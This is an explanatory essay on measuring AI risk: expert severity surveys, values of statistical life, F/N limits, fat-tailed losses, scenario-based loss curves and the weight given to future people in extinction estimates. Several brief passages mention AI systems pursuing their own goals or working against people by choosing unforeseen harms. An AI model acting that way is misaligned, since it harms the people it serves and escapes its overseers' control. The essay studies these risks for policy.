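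The workbook combines severity with nine levels of likelihood to give a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a harm at the bottom of level 2 and a one-in-a-million chance of one at the bottom of level 5 both get a 5. This is reasonable if only expected deaths matter, because the first is 2 expected deaths and the second is 3.5. The top risk level is less precise, since it covers a one-in-ten chance of either 3.5 million or 500 million deaths.

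When assessors have rated all the scenarios, the workbook reports the highest risk level among them instead of adding the levels up. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule so that a long list of small risks couldn't dilute the worst one, as it could in an average. But the rule makes the overall rating a poor measure of total harm, because an AI system with 50 scenarios at risk level 5 gets the same rating as a system with only one.

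### A survey of 272 experts

The largest exercise of this kind for AI is the Delphi study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds from September to November 2025. The experts could revise their answers between rounds, and 214 completed all three.

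The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and scams to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, covering the period to September 2030. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

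The researchers adapted their scale from the AI Harm Framework, which Hoffmann and Frase published in 2023 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and from a set of severity scales by Simon Mylius. The resulting table has ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and harm to human rights, to democratic norms and to privacy. Four of them appear below.

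| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
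| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

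Some of the scale's equivalences are hard to accept. It puts the theft of more than a million people's data, which happens many times a year, at the same level as an authoritarian takeover or several hundred thousand deaths. It classes election interference as "minor", along with a loss of $50,000.

In the business-as-usual scenario, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic measures, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

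### Average severity and the chance of catastrophe

The same answers produce two different rankings. One ranks the risks by mean severity, which the researchers calculated by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. The other ranks them only by the probability of level 5. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
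|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, ties for first place on mean severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. False information is almost level with the leaders on mean severity but far behind them on the chance of catastrophe. AI pursuing its own goals is not among the top five for mean severity, yet its chance of catastrophe under business as usual is well above that of false information. That chance must have been around 17%, because pragmatic measures cut it by about 8 percentage points, to 9%.

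The rankings differ because mean severity treats the five levels as evenly spaced, scoring them from 1 to 5. For example, suppose one invented risk has a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm, so its mean is 3.5 and its chance of catastrophe is zero. A second has a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, 30% of severe, 30% of substantial, 10% of minor and 10% of negligible, so its mean is 3.4. Mean severity ranks the first risk higher. But if a substantial harm kills ten people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one two million, the first risk has about 5,000 expected deaths and the second about 403,000.

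A funder who wants to prevent mass death should therefore use the chance of catastrophe or, better, an estimate of deaths. Mean severity is more useful to someone who cares about frequent, moderate harms, but the differences among mean scores from 3.44 to 3.49 are too small to matter even for that purpose.

The experts also picked the three risks that worried them most, without using the scale. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this vote but 20th by mean severity. The researchers suggest that the experts may have been influenced by familiar dangers outside their own fields, or may have cared about something the scale doesn't measure. Both are plausible, and the second is a reason not to treat the scale as a complete account of what experts value.

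### How the anchors affect the 10% figure

The researchers describe 10% as a reference point for comparing risks, with no special meaning, and warn that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across it. They also say that anchors at the same level might not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in, for example, might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than more than one million.

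The survey's threshold for catastrophic financial loss was originally $10 billion. After six experts tested the survey, the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss now belongs to no level. An expert who sees an 8% chance of losses over $100 billion and a 6% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion could therefore put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 8% to 14%, depending on how much of that 6% they count as catastrophic.

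A harm's rating also depends on whether the experts had yearly or total losses in mind. One expert wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. A loss of $20 billion falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic, but five years of such losses add up to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the uplift, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Their example was a formula that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members may then miss out on transplants and die. But if the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurers won't pay for, the formula may not be the reason they die. Experts who answered differently would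 have given different severities for the same facts.

The number of columns can make an even larger difference. If a risk had a 2% chance of reaching the catastrophic level in each of ten independent kinds of harm, its chance of reaching that level in at least one would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An expert who thought only about deaths would answer 2% instead. The researchers concede that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, perhaps because money is easy to quantify.

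This makes the results hard to compare with other forecasts. The 2026 forecasting panel's answers imply a roughly 16% chance that AI will cause an event by 2031 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5% by 2030, for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their death threshold was 20,000 times as high and their financial threshold was the same. Intangible harms could explain part of the difference. The choice of experts could explain more of it, since the Delphi participants work on AI risk, rated only their own specialities and had no record as forecasters. The researchers mention all of these as possible reasons for high estimates.

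If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of happening and were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. But many of them overlap, as the calamities on Samotsvety's list do, so the chance is lower and a catastrophe is not almost certain.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, states that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The full study supports this with dam safety guidelines, which mainly limit the expected loss of life. By such standards, a 10% chance of a million deaths would plainly be intolerable, but a 10% chance of losing $100 billion with no deaths might not be. Readers can't tell from the published averages which of these outcomes the experts expected.

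### The price of a death

When a scale or law pairs a number of people with a sum of money, dividing the money by the number of people gives an amount per person. This amount varies greatly from one scale or law to another.

| Source of the thresholds | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, catastrophic level | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Six-level scale, most levels | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
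| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting panel of 2026 | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest. The rate also varies within the Delphi scale. The substantial level runs from one casualty to 99 and from $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty at both ends. The severe level ends at a million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death.

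These can be compared with a standard figure that governments use, the value of a statistical life. Economists often estimate it from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,370 a year to lower their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. It regularly raises the figure in line with prices and incomes, so the current value is probably a little higher.

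By that standard, the panel's thresholds imply a value per death about 146 times too high, and the Delphi study's imply one about 137 times too low. Wisakanto and colleagues' $10 million is close. SB 53's $20 million also looks close, but the law counts serious injuries equally with deaths, while the Department values a serious injury at only about a tenth of a death. At the Department's values, 50 deaths would be worth about $685 million and 50 serious injuries about $72 million, both less than the law's $1 billion threshold.

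The two harms in a definition like "50 deaths *or* $100 billion" need not be equally bad. Each may simply be large enough to deserve attention, so these definitions don't show that the legislators or the survey designers miscalculated. The panel's organisers wanted an event that forecasters could recognise, and their question doesn't commit them to valuing a life at $2 billion. Wisakanto and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly converted deaths into equally severe amounts of other harms.

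The trouble starts when a modeller treats "or" thresholds as an exchange rate. An obvious way to build a combined score is to divide each harm by its threshold and add the results:

score = deaths ÷ death threshold + dollars ÷ dollar threshold

Suppose a safeguard would prevent 1,000 deaths and cost the economy $1 billion. With the Delphi thresholds, the benefit is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001 and the cost is $1 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.01, so the safeguard does ten times as much harm as good. With the panel's thresholds, the benefit is 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 and the cost is still 0.01, so the safeguard does 2,000 times as much good as harm. At the Department of Transportation's rate, the lives saved are worth $13.7 billion, and almost any regulator would approve the safeguard.

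A modeller who only counts catastrophes makes a similar assumption without a formula. Under SB 53's thresholds, an attack that destroys $1.1 billion of data and an attack that kills 3,000 people each count as one catastrophe. A company that wanted to reduce its expected number of catastrophes as cheaply as possible might put all its effort into protecting data.

### Keeping the harms apart

The simplest way to avoid a doubtful exchange rate between harms is to report each one separately. Wisakanto and colleagues partly do this. They argue that a single figure for a whole AI system hides how its risks differ, so their workbook also sorts the results into six areas, including governance, critical infrastructure and public health.

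Separate reporting can settle more than one might expect. Imagine that a company has three ways to release a model.

| Release plan | Expected deaths | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $4 billion |
| B | 20 | $5 billion |
| C | 5 | $9 billion |

Plan B saves fewer lives and costs more than plan A, so we can reject it without an exchange rate between lives and dollars. Plan C would save five more lives than plan A and cost another $5 billion, or $1 billion per additional life. Only someone who values a life at more than $1 billion would choose C over A, so people who value a life at $10 million and people who value it at $20 million would both choose A.

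This works less well as the number of harms grows. If two plans are equally likely to be ahead on each of two independent kinds of harm, there is a 50% chance that one of them is ahead on both. With the Delphi study's ten kinds, the chance that one plan is ahead on all of them falls to about 0.2%. In nearly every case, someone would have to decide which harms matter more, and if the report gave no weights, that person might not explain how they decided.

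Separate columns can also lead readers to count the same harm more than once. A cyberattack on a hospital could appear under infrastructure, money and physical harm, and a reader who sees three bad columns may think it three times as serious as an epidemic that appears in only one.

### Stating the weights

The alternative is to combine the harms openly. The modeller gives each harm x a weight w and publishes both:

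total harm = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In the example above, a weight of $13.7 million per death gives plan A a total of about $4.1 billion and plan C about $9.1 billion. A weight of $2 billion reverses the order, with plan A at $24 billion and plan C at $19 billion. Readers who disagree with the modeller's weight can substitute their own, and the modeller can report the weight at which the decision changes. This approach seems best for most purposes when the harms have sensible units.

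A weighted sum of harms needs a quantity to multiply by each weight, and many harms don't have one. A modeller can count deaths, dollars and perhaps people under surveillance, but there is no agreed unit for damage to democratic norms. A weighted sum also assumes that each extra unit of harm is as bad as the last, and that enough of a benefit can make up for any amount of harm. Some people reject the second assumption outright because they would not accept the abolition of civil rights for any amount of money.

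The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. It tends to be higher in richer countries, so a model that used each country's own figure would give less weight to a death in a poor country. Multiplying deaths by this value is reasonable for a cyberattack on a hospital, but the result has no real meaning for human extinction. At $13.7 million each, the lives of everyone on Earth come to over $110,000 trillion, which is hundreds of times what the whole world could pay.

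### Using only the order of severity

People may agree on which of two harms is worse even if they can't agree on how much worse it is. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a method that is meant to need only this ranking. They argue that annotators will readily place a financial loss between a minor inconvenience and a bodily injury, but won't agree on how far apart the three are. Even the curators of a database of AI incidents have given different severity ratings to the same event.

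Vei and colleagues used 816 annotations of AI incidents from a public repository. Volunteers and experts had sorted the annotations by type of harm and by the group affected, such as workers, investors or vulnerable people. Vei and colleagues ranked the groups by the severity of harm to each. For each type of harm, they then plotted each group's rank, divided by the number of groups, against the cumulative share of annotations, starting with the lowest-ranked group. The area under this curve is the score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the harm falls on highly ranked groups. Political and physical harms scored highest, and Vei and colleagues report that the ranking of harm types was robust when they varied the order of the groups and added errors to the annotations.

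However, the method uses more than the order of the groups. Dividing each rank by the number of groups spaces the ranks equally, so the area depends only on the average rank. Suppose there are three groups, ranked 1 to 3. All incidents of harm X affect the middle group, so the average rank is 2 and the area is 0.5. For harm Y, 60% of incidents affect the lowest group and 40% the highest, so the average rank is 1.8 and the area is about 0.43. The method therefore ranks X as worse. But suppose that, compared with harm to the first group, harm to the second is twice as bad and harm to the third is ten times as bad. Then X scores 2 and Y scores 4.6, which makes Y worse even though the order of the groups is the same.

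Order alone supports some comparisons. One type of harm is worse than another, however the ranks are spaced, if its share of incidents at or above each rank is never smaller and is larger for at least one rank. X has more incidents at rank 2 or above, but Y has more at rank 3, so a method that used only the order would have to leave them unranked. With many types of harm, such gaps would probably be common, which may be why people prefer methods that always produce a full ranking.

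Vei and colleagues also rank the groups affected rather than what happened to them, so an insult to a vulnerable person can count for more than the death of a worker. They use each group's share of the incidents within a type of harm instead of the total number, so a type with ten incidents could outrank one with 10,000. This may suit a regulator who wants to know which existing harms fall most heavily on people who need protection, but it works badly for catastrophic risk, because the most serious disasters have never happened and have no incidents to rank.

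## Averages, extreme outcomes and the weight of future people

A modeller who counts only deaths does not have to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, but still has to decide how to summarise the possible death tolls. Suppose that bad medical advice from chatbots kills exactly 100 people every year, and that each year there is also a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive.

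| Summary for one year | Bad medical advice | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | 100% | 0.0001% |
| Most likely number of deaths | 100 | 0 |
| Chance that more than 10% of humanity dies | 0 | 0.0001% |

The extinction risk carries 80 times as many expected deaths as the medical advice, but the medical advice looks far worse when judged by the chance that anyone dies. The last row counts only extinction, so it would show zero for the medical advice even if that advice killed 100 million people a year.

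The extinction risk never kills the average of 8,000 people in any actual year, since it kills either nobody or everybody. Over a century, there is a 99.99% chance that the medical advice kills 10,000 people and extinction never happens. Anyone who judged the two risks by experience would almost certainly conclude that the medical advice was the only real danger.

### How regulators limit large accidents

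Safety regulators have long distinguished between individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, and societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators limit individual risk to one in a million a year. In the example above, the extinction risk gives each person exactly that chance of dying, so a regulator looking only at individual risk would consider it borderline.

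To limit societal risk, regulators use an F/N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often per year accidents kill at least N people. Both axes usually rise in multiples of ten. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and a plant fails if its curve rises above the limit at any point. A simple limit has the form

F(N) = C ÷ Nᵃ

where C sets the overall strictness and a sets the slope. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so the product of frequency and deaths stays the same. If a is 2, it must be 100 times as rare. The Netherlands has used a slope of 2 for hazardous sites, with guideline limits of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people, one in 10 million for 100 or more, and one in a billion for 1,000 or more.

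Suppose one plant has a 9-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a 2-in-10-million chance of one that kills 100. The first plant has 4.5 times as many expected deaths, yet it meets the Dutch limit and the second fails. With a slope of 1 from the same starting point, both would pass. The steeper Dutch limit is therefore stricter on large accidents than their expected deaths alone would require. One argument for this is that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. But a death is no less bad for the victim when no one else dies, and a regulator who spends heavily on preventing rare disasters may save fewer lives.

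Regulators disagree widely about where the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treated one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

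No limit of this kind appears to be in force for AI, and the main proposals don't draw one. Koessler and colleagues list the F/N diagram as one way to express a limit on risk. They recommend that companies set such limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends eventually stating tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. If severity means deaths, a fixed limit on that product is an F/N limit with a slope of 1, so it adds no extra aversion to large disasters. *Establishing ai risk thresholds report*, from the European think tank CFG, argues for strict thresholds like those for other high-risk technologies.

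Regulators could not simply extend an existing limit to AI. At eight billion deaths, the Dutch formula would permit one extinction in about 60 billion trillion years, and a slope of 1 would permit one in 80 trillion years. Nobody could show that any technology met either limit. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by using a few broad levels of severity. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a collection of limits from many industries, lists the American rules for aircraft, in which the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold from "major" to "hazardous" failures and again from "hazardous" to "catastrophic" ones. An AI regulator could do the same, but would have to decide whether extinction belongs at the same level as a million deaths.

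A limit must also specify whose risk it covers. If ten AI developers are each allowed a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a disaster, the public faces a yearly risk of up to ten in a million. American regulators dealt with a similar problem in space launches by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

### Why three numbers miss the worst losses

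Plotting a whole curve helps only if the model estimates extreme outcomes well. Murray and colleagues warn that SaferAI's method probably understates the total when losses are fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous events account for much of the damage.

Part of the reason is that the experts' best guess, minimum and maximum for each quantity describe uncertainty about the average, not how much one attack differs from another. In the invented case of 200 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss, the average annual loss is $10 million. If the experts knew all three inputs for certain, every run of the simulation would give $10 million, and the model would show no chance of a year above $15 million, when the real chance is about 14%. The probabilities of large losses from this kind of simulation therefore describe average annual damage and understate how bad a single year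 could be.

The shape of the distribution matters too. For quantities such as the damage per attack, the SaferAI team fits a curve that has a fixed minimum and maximum, and calculates its mean as

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

If the cost of an attack is estimated at a minimum of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a maximum of $10 million, the mean is about $3.2 million. Suppose instead that real losses follow a power law, in which every attack costs at least $1 million and the chance that one costs more than x million dollars is x⁻¹·¹. Half of the attacks would cost less than $1.9 million, but the mean would be $11 million. About one attack in 2,000 would cost more than $1 billion, and those attacks would account for half of all expected damage. An expert who had studied 1,000 attacks would have a 60% chance of never having seen one that costly.

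Better-informed experts could raise their estimate of the mean, but they would have to guess by how much. If the exponent in this example were 1 instead of 1.1, the formula would give an infinite mean, and any finite estimate would depend on the largest loss the modeller considered possible.

### Building a loss curve from imagined disasters

Modelers can't use past data to estimate the extreme end of the loss distribution for disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using fiction to estimate it. One team would write a detailed account of an AI catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate its likelihood and cost. An agency would combine these estimates with others based on real events, publish the result and commission another story.

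The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, given a specified wind direction. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch an attack in which a terrorist follows a model's instructions to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars.

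Suppose that underwriters have assessed three imagined disasters, and that no such disaster has ever occurred.

| Imagined disaster | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long power cut | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Attack on a subway | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 10,000 | $2 trillion | $200 million |

Adding the probabilities from the bottom up gives an exceedance curve, with a 0.01% chance of losing more than $1 trillion and a 0.11% chance of losing more than $10 billion. The expected loss is $260 million a year, whereas an analyst who used only historical losses would report zero. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, people who don't write scenarios still notice each imagined risk with some probability π, so on average they miss this much of its expected loss:

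shortfall = (1 − π) × yearly frequency × average loss

If π is 25%, they miss $150 million of the $200 million from the epidemic.

That shortfall is relative to the underwriters' estimate, which could be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the errors in estimated losses average to zero. If every underwriter put the chance of an epidemic ten times too high, the true total would be $80 million instead of $260 million, and no real epidemic would occur to reveal the error. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is a sensible precaution, because underwriters with no stake in a story can assign it a very low probability even if it is gripping.

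The proposal is better at finding neglected disasters than at measuring how large the worst could be. Its proofs assume that losses have a finite mean and variance, but the power law above has no finite variance. Carpenter and colleagues have not yet tried the proposal out. They acknowledge that real disasters may set one another off, and that an AI system working against people might choose harms nobody had imagined. For that reason, they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

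### Extinction and the people who would never be born

An estimate of lives or money lost usually includes only people who already exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this leaves out most of what is bad about extinction. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a billion years.

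Bostrom quantified the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, it could hold 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. The same reasoning applies to other permanent losses, including disempowerment, if they would remove most of the value of those lives.

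The size of the gap depends on which future people count and how many there would be. Every row of the table except the last uses 130 million births a year, close to the present number. The table also assumes that humanity recovers from a 99% catastrophe fast enough to leave the long-run total almost unchanged.

| Who counts | Lives lost or prevented by extinction | Lives lost if 99% die |
|---|---|---|
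| Only people alive now | 8 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Also future people, with a discount of 1% a year | 21 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Also future people, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 138 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Also Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people | 10 million billion | 7.9 billion |

The third row reflects an objection that the philosopher David Thorstad has developed. Preventing one extinction event secures a billion-year future only if nothing else wipes out humanity sooner. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% every year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. People who think the risk is high therefore have less reason to expect a very long future, unless they also think the risk will soon fall.

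Some philosophers reject the argument more directly by taking a person-affecting view of ethics, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist don't miss anything, so extinction is about 1% worse than the death of 99% of humanity. This view fits the common belief that couples who decide not to have children do not wrong the children they might have had.

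Parfit himself raised the best-known problem for the person-affecting view. Large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. If a government exhausts the soil and causes hardship in 200 years, the people who suffer would not have existed under a different policy. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy therefore harmed none of them, a conclusion few people accept. Giving possible future people a small weight as a compromise doesn't settle the question either. With 10¹⁶ of them, a weight of one millionth each still adds up to 10 billion lives, more than everyone alive today.

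Other critics accept that future people matter but distrust multiplying huge numbers of them by tiny probabilities. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion saves a million lives on average, yet nobody can tell a reduction that small from none at all. Anyone who claims that enough lives are at stake could then justify funding their project ahead of a hospital. One response is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero, but the result then depends on the period over which the analyst measures the risk. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a yearly extinction risk of one in a million counts as zero, while the same risk over a century, one in 10,000, is still included.

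The objection is weaker when the probabilities are not tiny. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%. But a funder needs to know how much a particular project would reduce that risk, and the reduction could be tiny even if the risk is large.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and survival

The economist Charles Jones brought these choices into a single model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asks how long a society should use an AI technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. His outcome variables are consumption per person and the probability that humanity survives, which he combines into expected welfare. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. If people start with consumption c₀ and use AI for T years,

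expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption c. Welfare is highest if they stop when

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

Jones estimates that a year of life is currently worth about 6 years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop using AI when the value reaches 10.

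How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, even if the assumptions about AI stay the same. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If the benefit shrinks faster, so that wellbeing has an upper limit (a standard risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

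Jones then supposes that AI also lowers mortality, for example by curing diseases. The acceptable risk rises sharply, even for people who would gain little from more consumption. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra purchases do, and for a person alive today, dying of cancer is about as bad as dying because of AI.

A simplified calculation shows how much this result depends on who counts. Suppose that eight billion people have 40 years left on average, and that AI will either double this to 80 or kill everyone. If only their years of life count, the gamble is worthwhile up to a 50% chance of extinction. If we also count 130 billion future people, who would live 80 years each even if the present generation refused the gamble, because somebody would develop a safer AI later, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 3%. With 10¹⁶ future people, it falls to one in 2.5 million.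 A company and its critics could therefore agree about what AI will do but disagree about whether to build it.

### Decisions without a probability of catastrophe

All these calculations depend on a probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines that someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so Belief, his term for the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so Plausibility, the share that the evidence against doesn't rule out, is 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, since one of the three sides seen has a star.

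For AI, Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%. So does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way. Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, using 25% for the worried group's probability of catastrophe and 0.1% for the sceptics'. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics were far more confident of the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody can tell whether they did, because the groups were not asked how strong they thought the evidence was. Lohn would keep the probability question, but wants policymakers also to ask how strong the evidence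 is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against.

The extra questions can greatly change the result when analysts combine several experts' judgments. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both experts are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead certain that the rest holds no catastrophe, a standard rule for combining evidence puts both figures at 4.2%. Another rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that having several rules with such different answers is an important shortcoming. He also says that experts have had less practice at judging Belief than probability, and that both are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

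Belief and Plausibility describe the evidence, but a regulator still needs a rule for acting on it. Minimax regret is a rule that requires no probabilities. Under it, the regulator chooses the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose that delaying a safe AI would cause a million deaths because new medicines would arrive late, and that approving a dangerous one would kill eight billion people. The regulator would choose delay. The same reasoning would delay any other product that somebody could imagine ending the world, however weak the evidence, so the regulator needs a test of which disasters to take seriously. Requiring high Plausibility would let ignorance alone justify a delay, while requiring high Belief would let a developer avoid one by never looking for evidence of danger.

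## Harms and people the models leave out

An analyst who compares a delayed medicine with human extinction has already chosen which outcomes to count. This comparison leaves out workers rejected by biased hiring programs and towns that gradually lose their employers. Critics say that quantitative models of AI risk miss slow harms, don't show who suffers, and leave out rights violations and some possible victims. These criticisms are more accurate for some models than for others.

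### Harm without a starting event

SaferAI's method handles sudden harm much better than slow harm. Murray and colleagues meant it to cover the four risks that the European code names, but they do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that spread through society over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Slow harm is hard to model this way because the formula's first term is how often someone sets off a sequence of events, so there has to be a start that somebody can count. That works for phishing campaigns but not for the decline of a profession in which employers hire slightly fewer graduates each year. A modeller could treat each lost job as a separate event, but adding up the lost wages would miss the effects of many people losing their jobs together, such as falling tax revenue and closing shops.

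The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that slow harm can also end in existential catastrophe. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that AI threatens humanity through abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent system. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

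Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official sources riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A model of cyberattacks would count the blackout, but much of the final damage would come from the years of smaller harms that left society unable to cope.

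A yearly count of harms can miss risk that builds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a healthy society has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of collapsing without recovery, and that AI's smaller harms raise that chance by 10% every year. The first increase is only 1 in 100,000, which a regulator might reasonably ignore. Over 40 years, the chance of collapse is about 4.3%, compared with 0.4% if the yearly chance had stayed constant. If an earthquake triggered the collapse, a rule that attributes a disaster to its immediate cause would assign none of the extra risk to AI.

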